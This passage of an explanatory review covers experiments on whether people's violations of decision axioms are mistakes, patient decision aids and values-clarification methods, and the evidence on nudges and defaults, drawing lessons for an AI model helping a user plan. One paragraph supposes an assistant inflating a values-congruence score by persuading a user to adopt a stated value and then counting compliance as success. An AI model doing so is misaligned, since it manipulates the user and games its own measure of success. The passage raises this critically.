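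A similar doubt applies to the people who did change their choices, since some people will evidently adjust their choices to suit almost any rule they have agreed to. When participants had adopted a reversed rule and then broken it, they changed their lottery choices to fit that rule 20% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence alone on 500 people online, who changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was the real axiom or its reverse.

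The online participants also took a test of whether they stop to check an answer that comes quickly to mind. When their lottery choices conflicted with independence, those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into a correlation, but if careful thought led people to accept independence, we would expect the more reflective participants to side with it more often, and they did so less often.

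One participant in the study switched every choice that broke the rule, writing that these "were the ones that troubled me most to choose". If the options were too hard to compare, the participant may have taken a new preference from the rule rather than returned to one they already had.

### Which violations people take back

*When Choices Are Mistakes* quickly became influential. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) examined 86 works that cite it and found that 64% used it to support the idea that people who break axioms are making mistakes. They then reanalysed the original data, giving equal weight to each person who violated an axiom, however many times they did so, and comparing each axiom with its reverse. People corrected violations of the axiom reliably more often than violations of its reverse for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the irrelevance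 of extra options.

The transitivity result agrees with Tversky's 1969 report that students often made circular choices but endorsed transitivity when someone pointed the circle out. But Bayle and colleagues note that two of the three transitivity problems had an option clearly better than the others, so the violations were probably slips that almost anyone would take back. Circular choices among closely matched options may be harder to give up.

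The reanalysis provides very little evidence about consistency because only 5% of participants had adopted the reverse of that axiom, which left almost nothing to compare it with. People changed their choices in 79% of the conflicts with the axiom itself. The evidence against independence is stronger. The online experiment with 500 people also found no difference between the rule and its reverse, and in Humphrey and Kruse's two recent and much larger versions of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, participants often kept choices that broke Savage's principle, even after reading his argument for it.

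Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested only one axiom, the irrelevance of extra options. People who had adopted the axiom and then broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The original finding held up, but the gap was smaller than among the Ohio participants, who by the same measure had corrected about 71% of their violations of the axiom and 17% for its reverse. In the new sample, 78% adopted the axiom and 51% adopted its reverse, so at least 29% must have adopted both, although the two rules contradict each other. Many of them probably didn't understand what they were agreeing to.

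Bayle and colleagues suggest that people can recognise a violation of a simple rule but may miss a violation of a complicated one, even when it is explained to them. If so, pointing out inconsistencies will help only with rules that people can easily grasp. But Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who violate independence may understand the rule and reject it. People who don't understand a conflict haven't intentionally violated the rule, but these experiments can't distinguish them from people who reject it, because both groups leave their choices as they are.

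### When breaking a rule makes sense

The Ohio participants never saw a reason to break an axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used lotteries that provide one. Their example, with prizes in euros, is a choice between two lotteries whose prizes depend on the same random draw:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
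| Lottery 1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also gives a 42% chance of €9, while Lottery 2 gives a 38% chance of €9. Otherwise, both pay nothing. Lottery 1 is therefore better by an average of 36 cents, and under the principle of dominance, everyone should choose it.

The lotteries look different when compared column by column. Someone who picks Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of ending up with nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30. With Lottery 2, she can miss out on at most €21. If her regret were proportional to the amount she missed, Lottery 1 would still be the better choice, because she would miss €7.62 on average instead of €7.98. But large regrets may hurt disproportionately. If regret grows with the square of the amount, for instance, its average is about 195 for Lottery 1 and 122 for Lottery 2. Someone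 who feels this way can knowingly give up 36 cents on average to avoid the risk of missing out on €30. In a 1992 experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 participants chose Lottery 2. Theorists disagree about whether avoiding regret is rational, but it is at least a reason someone could give for that choice.

Herweg and colleagues made three main changes to Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They left out the reversed rules, which they thought had made the real axioms look good by comparison. They displayed the lotteries so participants could see what each would pay on the same draw. They also let everyone revise their choices, whether or not those choices broke an axiom, and showed all of a person's choices about one axiom together. To sound more neutral, they called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of decision rules.

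The main analysis covered 237 people, mostly students, in Bonn. On average, they adopted 61% of the axioms, well below the 85% in Ohio. Dominance was still adopted by 83%, but only 40% wanted branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues also explained the rules in more detail, so the absence of reversed rules may not account for the whole drop.

They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up adopting the axiom and following it in their choices, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. In 59% of cases there was no violation, and 16% were unclear. Of the remaining quarter, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence. Their version of consistency was stricter than the Ohio one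 because it required people to treat two lotteries alike if they offered the same chances of the same prizes, even when the prizes fell on different draws.

The 70% figure is probably too high. Participants counted as having made a mistake only if they went back and changed something, so someone who declined the rule at the start, broke it and then clicked through the final stage without changing anything would count as an intentional violator. People can also decline such a rule just because they like making their own choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck recognised. Herweg and colleagues reply that participants changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. So some people did turn against a rule after seeing what it implied. In the other 71% of intentional cases, participants had declined the rule from the start, and we can't tell how many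 had thought about it.

### Showing people two answers to one question

Benjamin and colleagues confronted people with their inconsistencies without naming any rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, with each outcome stated as the amount they could spend every year from age 65. The students saw the same investments in several formats. One format presented the investment as a gamble in two stages, at ages 35 and 50. Another showed only the final outcomes and their overall probabilities. The students' initial choices differed between these two formats about 26% of the time.

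When a student had answered differently in the two situations, both answers appeared on one screen. The student said whether it made sense to choose differently or the choices should be the same. Those who wanted the same choice in both situations could then pick the one they preferred, keep their two answers, or reverse both.

People may change their answers simply because a researcher asks them to look again. Benjamin and colleagues tested for this with placebo revisions, asking the same questions about pairs of choices that already agreed. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later changed only 1.9% of these pairs, but they made 46.0% of the conflicting pairs consistent. Over the two sessions, their share of possible conflicts between formats fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and their circular choices fell from 38.1% of the possible total to 5.3%.

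One kind of conflict didn't decline. Some students chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had themselves turned down a safe investment at 35, although the options at 50 were the same either way. The rate of this conflict was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps these students thought it was fair to compare their later choices with an option they had turned down.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students why they had revised their choices or left them in conflict. Of those who left a conflict standing, 57% said the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 25% said some of the options were equally good. Of those who revised, 46% said they had made a mistake when they first chose, and 38% said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that the students came to understand their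 preferences better. But the students could also have become consistent by forming new preferences during the experiment rather than by recovering ones they already had.

The second session gives some evidence on whether students were uncovering stable preferences. If they were, their revised choices should agree across the two sessions more closely than their first choices did. Revised choices matched 72% of the time, only slightly more than the 68% for first choices. Even among students who saw the same sums of money both times, agreement rose only from about 73% to 78%. Students had become much more consistent within each session, but many of their answers still changed from one month to the next.

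Some students had no underlying ranking of the options. When students declined to rank options over which their preferences were circular, their most common explanation (46%) was that they didn't know which they preferred.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a revision only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of violations that were intentional fell by around 30 percentage points for every axiom, including from 45% to 13% for dominance and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. The two headline results therefore conflict less than they seem to. People who say they want a rule often side with it when they resolve a conflict, while people who never wanted it mostly keep breaking it.

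The choice of axiom matters nearly as much, since people are much more willing to reverse a choice influenced by an irrelevant extra option than one that violates the independence axiom. Any single estimate of how many violations are mistakes is an average over the axioms and problems the researchers chose.

It is less clear how much depends on whether people can see a reason to break the rule. Benjamin and colleagues argue that a rule can be "seductive" when it is stated simply and nothing reminds people why they might want an exception. The reversed rules don't correct for this, because nobody has a good reason to follow them. Herweg and colleagues tested part of the idea by showing another 112 people the same lotteries in the plainer format from Ohio, which hides what each lottery would have paid on the same draw. Nobody broke dominance, but for the other three axioms, between 71% and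 87% of the clear violations were still intentional, much as before. The plain format also made it obvious which lottery was better, so hiding the regret may not be what stopped people from breaking dominance. But the format doesn't seem to explain why people stood by their other violations.

Pressure to please the researcher is the hardest influence to rule out. The placebo revisions show that students didn't change their answers just because someone asked about them. But students may take it as criticism when they hear that two answers conflict, and the placebos couldn't test for this because they contained no conflict. Benjamin and colleagues' own screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. They later recommended "and" instead, since "but" hints at an error. Hardly any students said that they had answered as the researchers wanted, though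 people may not notice such pressure or admit to it.

Slovic and Tversky noted that the more a researcher does to make sure people understand an axiom, the more pressure people may feel to accept it. One way to reduce that pressure is to say nothing about a conflict. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman showed people some of their earlier lottery choices and let them revise. Average consistency with expected utility theory rose from 0.68 to 0.76 on an index related to Afriat's, which has a maximum of 1. People evidently remove some inconsistencies without being told about any rules, but they leave many in place. They may also miss conflicts they would have wanted to fix.

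### From lotteries to weekends

These experiments are most informative about choices that resemble them, such as choosing between pension funds or insurance policies when the chances are known. Even for these choices, the evidence is limited, because Nielsen and Rehbeck used prizes of up to $30, and Benjamin and colleagues asked people mostly between 18 and 22 to imagine being 65. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a financial adviser or a health coach could help clients by holding them to a rule they want to follow, but they leave the question open. They also caution that their results don't prove that violations are mistakes in general.

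The mother who works at weekends differs from the students because no axiom settles what putting family first requires of her. She also cares about putting family first, whereas transitivity is only a constraint on her choices. She could give up a rule about lotteries and lose nothing, but giving up "family comes first" might change how she sees herself. Changing her behaviour would be harder too. A student can revise a lottery choice with a click, while the mother would have to refuse her manager and perhaps find another way to pay the school fees. The difficulty could make her less willing to change than the students were, or the importance of the matter could make her more willing, and an assistant can't tell which from the laboratory percentages.

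Still, one result from Ohio should make an assistant cautious about relying on what the user has told it. People who endorsed a rule broke it at least as often as people who didn't, and some gave up the rule when they saw the conflict. A person can sincerely make a general statement and still decide to revise it. In the experiments, people also responded to the same kind of conflict in different ways, so even a reliable average wouldn't show what the user would do.

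It would help to know whether people live by their revised choices. Benjamin and colleagues suggest checking whether participants later make real decisions that match their final answers, but they had no data to check this.

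## What have patient decision aids done to people's choices and values?

The best-tested tools for matching choices to values come from medicine, where many decisions have no single right answer. Hormone replacement therapy, for example, relieves the symptoms of menopause and protects the bones, but it raises the risk of breast cancer, heart disease and stroke. *Are patient decision aids effective?* (Shaffer and Hulsey, 2009) points out that a doctor can't tell a woman whether to take it without knowing how she weighs these benefits and risks. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that sets out medical options and helps patients work out what matters to them.

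At a minimum, an aid states the decision, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients clarify their values. The simplest aids help patients clarify their values by describing the options in enough detail for them to imagine living with each one. Others add an exercise. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 kinds of exercise. A patient might rate how much each outcome matters, rank the outcomes, divide a fixed number of points among them, or say how many years of life she would give up to avoid a certain condition.

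Some aids also calculate which option best fits the patient's answers, a method called multicriteria decision analysis. Suppose a cancer patient gives 70 of her 100 points to certainty that the cancer is gone and 30 to a quick recovery. If surgery scores 8 out of 10 for certainty and 3 for recovery, its total is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. If radiotherapy scores 6 and 9, its total is 6.9. Radiotherapy fits her answers slightly better, although surgery scores higher on what she cares about most.

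Designers disagree about whether an aid should do this calculation. The people who helped develop the aid in *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* (2022) expected feedback based on their answers, but a widely used template from Ottawa leaves patients to judge which option fits. A calculated result saves patients some difficult arithmetic, but it can look like a recommendation.

### What the trials found

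The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combines 209 trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. On 100-point scales, people who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on knowledge and about 8 points higher on feeling clear about their values than people who received usual care. They were also nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and less likely to leave the decision to their clinician.

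Aids also improved values congruence, the match between a person's choice and their stated values. In 21 trials with 9,377 participants, people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. If 40 in 100 patients would do so under usual care, 70 in 100 would with an aid. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this result, compared with high confidence in the knowledge result. Some of the improvement may come from better information, since a patient who misunderstands a treatment can easily choose against her own values.

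Witteman and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the values exercise by comparing people who did an explicit exercise with people who did none or were only encouraged to imagine the options. In the 11 trials with usable figures, the exercise reduced the share of choices that conflicted with stated values by a modest 4 percentage points, and many participants were only imagining that they faced the decision. Exercises that calculated the best-fitting option did better than the others, but Witteman and colleagues warn that this may be partly because the program tells a patient which option fits her answers and the researchers then check whether she chose it.

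The Cochrane reviewers found no difference in regret across 22 trials of decision aids. We might expect people to regret their choices less if aids help them choose what they really want, but regret also depends on how well a treatment works, and it may take time to develop. Witteman and colleagues cite a prostate cancer trial in which a values exercise reduced regret, but only after a year.

Trials also often measure decisional conflict, meaning how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported people feel about a decision. A low score doesn't necessarily mean people have clarified their values. In *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid* (2025), people in Hong Kong chose between face-to-face and online therapy for depression. Decisional conflict fell more among those who used the aid, but the reliable gains were in feeling informed, feeling supported and thinking they had decided well, not in feeling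 clear about their values. An aid may also add little to a good conversation. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* (2026) reports that patients' average conflict score fell from 57 to 10 after counselling alone, and from 43 to 9 after counselling with an aid. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the aid had no effect on overall scores.

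### How researchers score a match

To measure values congruence, researchers have to predict what each person should choose, given what that person says matters. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the measure depends on that prediction. In the study, 282 people who had had other kinds of cancer imagined being diagnosed with early lung cancer. They read about surgery and a precise form of radiotherapy, which offered about equal chances of survival. Surgery gave more certainty that the cancer was gone, but radiotherapy had milder short-term effects.

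One group only read the information, and another also ranked six features of the treatments by importance. A third group compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments, such as one with severe side effects and high certainty of success against one with few side effects and low certainty. The program chose each pair based on the person's earlier answers, then estimated how much weight they gave each feature and showed them the result. It didn't tell them which treatment fitted best, because Yılmaz and colleagues thought that might steer people too strongly.

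Comparing treatments didn't make people feel clearer about their values. Average clarity scores were 82 out of 100 for people who only read the information, 85 for those who ranked the features and 81 for those who compared treatments, and the differences could easily be chance. But the odds that someone's preferred treatment matched their values were about 2.4 times as high after the comparisons as after reading alone. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that people who had only read about the treatments may have wrongly felt that they knew what mattered to them. If so, a match between people's values and their preferred treatment could be a better sign of clear values than feeling clear about them.

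The result may instead reflect how Yılmaz and colleagues measured congruence. They devised their score after collecting the data, and they didn't measure values in the same way in every group. For people who compared treatments, the score used the feature the program had weighted most heavily. For the others, it used the feature they had ranked first, or second if they had put survival first. People who had only read the information did this ranking after they had stated their preferred treatment. Because the score used only one feature, the patient who gave 70 points to certainty would count as choosing against her values if she picked radiotherapy, even though radiotherapy fits her full set of answers better.

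The comparisons also shifted people's preferences toward surgery. On a scale from 0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy, the average was 6.3 after only reading and 5.0 after the comparisons. The exercise may have drawn attention to the greater certainty of surgery, which some people had overlooked. It could equally have made certainty seem more important to them than before, and a higher congruence score is consistent with both explanations.

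Suppose half of 100 patients care most about certainty and the other half about avoiding side effects, and 70 of them choose the treatment that matches their priority. They are then given a new decision aid that opens with a frightening account of cancer coming back. All 100 now say that certainty matters most, and all 100 choose surgery, the treatment that matches it. Congruence, the share of patients whose choice matches their stated values, has risen from 70% to 100%, but up to 50 people may have stopped considering something they cared about. An assistant could score well in the same way by persuading a user to say that family comes first, then counting every Sunday the user keeps free as a success.

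Trials suggest that the exercises influence what people say they value. Witteman and colleagues report that different exercises produced different answers about what mattered most to people. In a trial on prostate cancer screening, men who rated and ranked the outcomes put more weight on the risk of dying, while men who chose between hypothetical tests put slightly less weight on it. Discussions can also change choices. Among 894 women with heavy periods, those who talked through what mattered to them were less likely to have the more invasive treatment, whereas information alone had no effect on treatment choices. The women who talked were also more satisfied, so the discussion may well have helped them. But nobody can tell from a congruence score whether the discussion revealed their values or changed them.

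### When everything matters

Even without a decision aid, people often give answers that can't guide a choice. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017) asked 810 patients aged 50 or over at Canadian family practices to rate the importance of various goals for care near the end of life from 1 to 10. The median rating was 10 for being comfortable, for having more time with family and for not having a prolonged death. The results section gives a median of 8 for living as long as possible, though the discussion gives it as 10.

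Howard and colleagues found almost no relationship between how highly people rated living longer and how highly they rated comfort, with a correlation of 0.08. The researchers had expected people who cared more about living longer to care less about comfort. The ratings also barely predicted which treatment people wanted, from comfort care alone to every possible measure, including resuscitation. Those associations were between 0.03 and 0.13, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. Howard and colleagues conclude that patients may not realise they will have to trade one goal against another.

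But it isn't inconsistent to want both comfort and more time with one's family. These goals conflict only when a treatment offers more time but less comfort. Most of the patients were well and didn't face that choice, and the survey didn't require them to give anything up. According to *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* (2016), rating exercises can fail when a patient rates everything as equally important, and exercises that make people trade outcomes against each other work better. However, a forced ranking produces an order of priorities even for someone who didn't have one before.

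### Coherent or accurate?

In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007) doubted that existing aids could or should clarify people's values, though they agreed that people need clear values to make decisions under uncertainty. They wanted researchers to settle several ethical and methodological questions before anyone routinely endorsed values clarification exercises. They also proposed that aids stop trying to reduce decisional conflict, an aim they considered conceptually untenable.

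Their second proposal is easy to defend when a woman feels torn about hormone therapy because she understands it well. An aid that made her feel settled wouldn't necessarily improve her decision. In the lung cancer trial, among people who were confident with numbers, those who compared treatments felt more conflict afterward than those who only read the information. The exercise may have confused them or shown them how hard the choice was.

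Shaffer and Hulsey make the case against values exercises. The exercises assume that patients already have stable preferences about states of health, but experiments since the 1970s suggest that people often construct their preferences when asked, and that the wording of the question affects which preferences they form. The exercises also assume that patients can predict how they will feel. But people without a chronic illness expect life on dialysis to be worse than patients on dialysis report, probably because they underestimate how well they would adapt.

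These problems matter because there are two ways to judge a decision, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond called coherence and correspondence. A decision is coherent if it follows from the person's own values and beliefs. Correspondence means accuracy, which researchers check against outside facts such as how long patients live and how well they feel. Shaffer and Hulsey describe a man with early prostate cancer who is choosing between surgery and monitoring. Surgery prevents the cancer from spreading in a small proportion of men, but often causes impotence and incontinence. If he thinks incontinence would be unbearable, choosing monitoring is coherent. If he would in fact have adapted within a year, his decision is still coherent, but it depends on a bad prediction.

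Most researchers chose to measure coherence. In the first Cochrane review, from 2003, only seven of 35 trials measured patients' health, and five of those found no significant difference. After specialists debated the evidence in 2006, a vote split about evenly on whether aids improved clinical decisions. Researchers had practical reasons for their choice. Survival takes years to measure, and people tend to judge a decision more kindly if it happens to turn out well. Accuracy also can't fully replace values, because if surgery adds months of life but makes them less comfortable, someone still has to decide which outcome is better.

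Shaffer and Hulsey recommend that every trial measure both. At least one trial since then has had an encouraging result on health. HealthExec's *AI decision aid improves patient outcomes* describes a trial of 129 people with knee arthritis who were considering joint replacement. Those who used an AI-based aid had better knee function afterward than those who received only educational material. But the aid combined education, questions about preferences and predictions of each patient's surgical results, so the predictions may have helped more than the questions.

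The researchers who write international standards for decision aids have kept values exercises, though Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues acknowledged in *Clarifying values: an updated review* (2013) that no single method was best. Witteman and colleagues later recommended that every aid include one. They still wanted trials to report decisional conflict, which Nelson and colleagues had wanted to drop as an aim. To the worry that such exercises impose an ideal of rational choice, they replied that patients don't have to deliberate about every option or reach a fully rational decision. However, they accepted that researchers disagree about whether what matters to people can be measured, and that measuring whether choices match values might itself affect a decision.

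Howard and colleagues give the best answer to the argument that people construct their preferences. If people form preferences only when they face a choice, it is better to form them with the trade-offs in front of them than in a hurry at a hospital bedside. That is a good reason to use an aid. But the aid is then helping to form the patient's values, so its designers can't defend every change by saying that the patient wanted it all along.

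### A tool that demands consistency

Unlike most values exercises, the analytic hierarchy process checks whether people's answers are consistent with one another. The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed it in the 1970s. A patient compares her criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important, 5 strongly more and 9 extremely more. A program then turns these comparisons into a weight for each criterion.

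Suppose a cancer patient has three criteria: certainty that the treatment worked (A), few side effects (B) and a quick recovery (C). She says A is moderately more important than B, B moderately more important than C, and A moderately more important than C. Her ranking is clear and transitive. But if "moderately more important" means three times as important, her first two answers imply that A is nine times as important as C, while her third answer puts it at only three times.

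The program measures this discrepancy with a consistency ratio. For three criteria, we can calculate it by first dividing the A:C answer by the product of the other two and taking the cube root, which gives *k* = ∛(3/9) ≈ 0.693. The sum 1 + *k* + 1/*k* is exactly 3 when the answers are perfectly consistent, and here it is about 3.136. We halve the excess to get 0.068, then divide by 0.58, the average for random answers, to get a consistency ratio of about 0.12. This is above the usual limit of 0.10, so the program would prompt her to reconsider.

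She could pass by changing any one of her three answers:

| | A:B | B:C | A:C | Consistency ratio | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Raise A:C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Lower A:B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Lower B:C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

These corrections can lead to different treatments. Suppose surgery gets 0.7 of the score for certainty and radiotherapy 0.3, while surgery gets 0.2 and radiotherapy 0.8 for each of side effects and recovery. Surgery's total is then 0.2 plus half the weight of certainty (A). If she raises A:C, surgery scores higher, by 0.52 to 0.48. If she lowers A:B, radiotherapy scores higher, by 0.54 to 0.46. Both sets of answers pass the test, so the test gives her no reason to prefer either.

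She probably did not make a mistake, either. Many people would use "moderately" for all three comparisons, since they are describing how strongly they feel rather than multiplying ratios. A warning can still be useful if it leads her to notice that she misread a question. But if she changes an answer only to clear the warning, the program will have made her more consistent by giving her weights she may never have held.

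Witteman and colleagues' review includes two trials of the analytic hierarchy process, both about prostate cancer screening. In a 2003 trial with 199 men, the exercise reduced screening overall, though screening rose among African American men and fell among white men. In a 2005 trial with 242 African American men, it increased screening. These results show that the exercise can change what people do, but not whether the men who changed their decisions were acting more in line with their values.

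### Letting people withdraw their answers

Health economists have tried a gentler way of dealing with inconsistent answers. They use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which rates a person's mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety at one of five levels each, giving 3,125 possible states of health. To value these states, researchers ask members of the public how many years of life they would give up for better health. Someone who finds seven years in full health as good as ten years in a particular state gives that state a value of 0.7. A negative value means the person considers the state worse than being dead.

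Some answers conflict, as when a person gives one state a higher value than another that is better in some respects and worse in none. In the feedback module, people see the ten states they have valued, ranked by their answers. They can withdraw any answer that seems out of place, but they can't replace it. The module doesn't identify the conflicts or suggest which answer is wrong.

In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner (2017) let 100 people in Germany review their answers and withdraw some of them. Forty people withdrew 67 of the 1,000 answers. The share of people with at least one conflict between their answers fell from 13% to 6%, while average values hardly changed. Some reduction was inevitable, because withdrawing answers can never create a conflict. But withdrawing only about 7% of the answers roughly halved that share, so people must have been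 fairly good at finding the inconsistent ones. Most said they liked being able to review their answers, although interviewers had to encourage some people strongly to do it.

A larger survey shows how often people leave conflicts alone. *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module to Model EQ-5D-5L Health States* (Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 1,014 people in Hong Kong, 287 of whom had given at least one inconsistent answer. After the feedback, 195 still had at least one, and 140 had withdrawn nothing. Those 140 may have missed the conflict or thought their answers were fine, but the module didn't include a question about their reasons.

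Of the 340 people who withdrew answers, 193 had no logical inconsistencies. They evidently objected to some of their answers for reasons that the researchers' rule didn't cover. For example, someone may have valued severe pain and severe immobility without breaking the rule, then seen the two values side by side and felt that one was too high. A program that showed people only their logical inconsistencies would have missed these objections.

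Wong and colleagues found that people who withdrew answers were, on average, younger, better educated and less likely to have been seriously ill, so removing their answers could change whose views count in the final values. The effect in Hong Kong was small. The estimated value of the worst possible state fell from −0.80 to −0.86, and most other estimates were similar. The module probably gave the researchers cleaner data, but because people couldn't revalue the states, it provides no evidence about what they would have preferred instead.

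### Aids built on language models

Chatbots can help a patient explore her values in conversation instead of through a fixed set of questions, but there is little evidence so far on how well this works. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) concludes that the research supports only "cautious interest", partly because the studies in one review were too varied to combine into an overall estimate.

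Early trials of chatbots have had mixed results. Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomly assigned 125 patients to use ChatGPT before their appointment, after it or not at all. Decisional conflict was the same in all three groups, immediately and three months later, but it was so low that there was little room for improvement. Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, found that patients with hip or knee arthritis felt clearer about their values after using a chatbot tailored to their goals. They scored 8 on a scale where lower is better, compared with 23 for patients who received usual care. These results are preliminary and come from only 51 patients. Both trials measured how patients felt about their decisions, not whether their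 choices matched their values.

A decision aid's questions may be more useful than its recommendations. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an aid that asked young people with arthritis about their preferences and then suggested a treatment. Three specialists reviewed its output for ten cases and found that it took adequate account of the patient's preferences 97% of the time but suggested an appropriate treatment only 70% of the time. The specialists rarely agreed on the best treatment, so the 70% figure partly reflects uncertainty in the field. Patients valued the questions, and one said they had raised something the patient hadn't "really been actively thinking about". As with older aids, the patient may have been recalling a value they already held or forming a new one.

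A model that acknowledges a patient's values may still give them little weight. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models, since replaced by newer versions, on cases based on real medical notes and varied what the patient said was important. The recommendation moved in the direction the patient wanted 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The models' default recommendations also differed, ranging from 2.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. Each model handled only 26 combinations of case and stated values, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a patient who hasn't yet decided what matters most could start from quite different advice depending on which assistant she uses.

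## Do nudges and defaults bring out people's preferences or create them?

People expect a patient decision aid to ask what matters to them, but most choices come without that question. A canteen manager puts the fruit at eye level, or an employer fills in a pension contribution, and people choose without wondering why the options are presented that way. This arrangement of options, including their order, wording and defaults, is called choice architecture, and it can change what people choose. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that steers people toward one option but leaves them free to take another. The best-known nudge is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. An AI assistant sets a default whenever it drafts next month's calendar and waits for the user to object.

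### Why people stay with a default

Leaving a default takes effort, even if it's only a form or a few clicks. People may also read a default as advice, assuming that whoever set it thought it suitable. It can also become a reference point, so that moving away from it feels like a loss. This is probably why the students wanted more than twice as much for a mug once they owned it. Whether the choice to keep a default is the person's own depends on which of these reasons led to it.

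Effort probably matters a great deal in organ donation. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which found that registration rates were nearly 60 percentage points higher in European countries that presume consent than in those where people must sign up. But Collins points out in *How big is the effect of a nudge?* that many of the countries that presume consent never ask people whether they want to donate. A person who objects typically has to find a form and fill it in. The high rate therefore includes people who have never considered the matter, and it is very weak evidence of what they want.

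Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which people could change the default with just a click. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. If the groups were alike, about 40% of people would have gone along with either default. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% of them agreed. By that standard, the opt-out default came close to what people chose for themselves, while the opt-in default understated their willingness to donate. But the question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when signing a real register.

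Someone who follows a default because she takes it as advice is still using her own judgment, but she may be wrong that it was meant as advice. Suppose an employer sets the default pension contribution at 3% because that costs it least. An employee who assumes that an expert picked the figure for her benefit has made a factual mistake, which she can correct once she learns why the employer chose it. A user could make the same mistake about a draft calendar if she assumes that the assistant left her Sundays free because of information it has about her.

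If the default works as a reference point, there may be no mistake to correct. An employee who starts with a 3% retirement contribution may see an increase to 6% as a pay cut, while one who starts at 6% may think dropping to 3% would leave her poorer in old age. Each can understand both options and still prefer the one she was given. Of the three explanations, this one comes closest to the view that the default created the preference.

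Some evidence suggests that nudges mostly help people act on preferences they already have. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-control, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they are told about the nudge. This is reassuring about people with settled preferences, but it also means that disclosing a default may do little to protect people who have none.

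### How large the effects are

Mertens and colleagues combined 447 measured effects from 212 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations (0.45 before a correction). At that size, the average person who was nudged would go further in the intended direction than about two-thirds of people who weren't. Defaults had larger effects than most nudges, averaging 0.62 before the correction. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

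Journals are more likely to publish a nudge that worked than one that failed, so a simple average of published results will be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that weighs several models of how unwelcome results go missing:

| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | 95% range after correction |
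|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Information, such as comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

The title of their paper overstates the results in the table. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the evidence was inconclusive, and the range is consistent with anything from no effect to a moderate one. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied within almost every group, so some nudges may work even where the average effect is zero.

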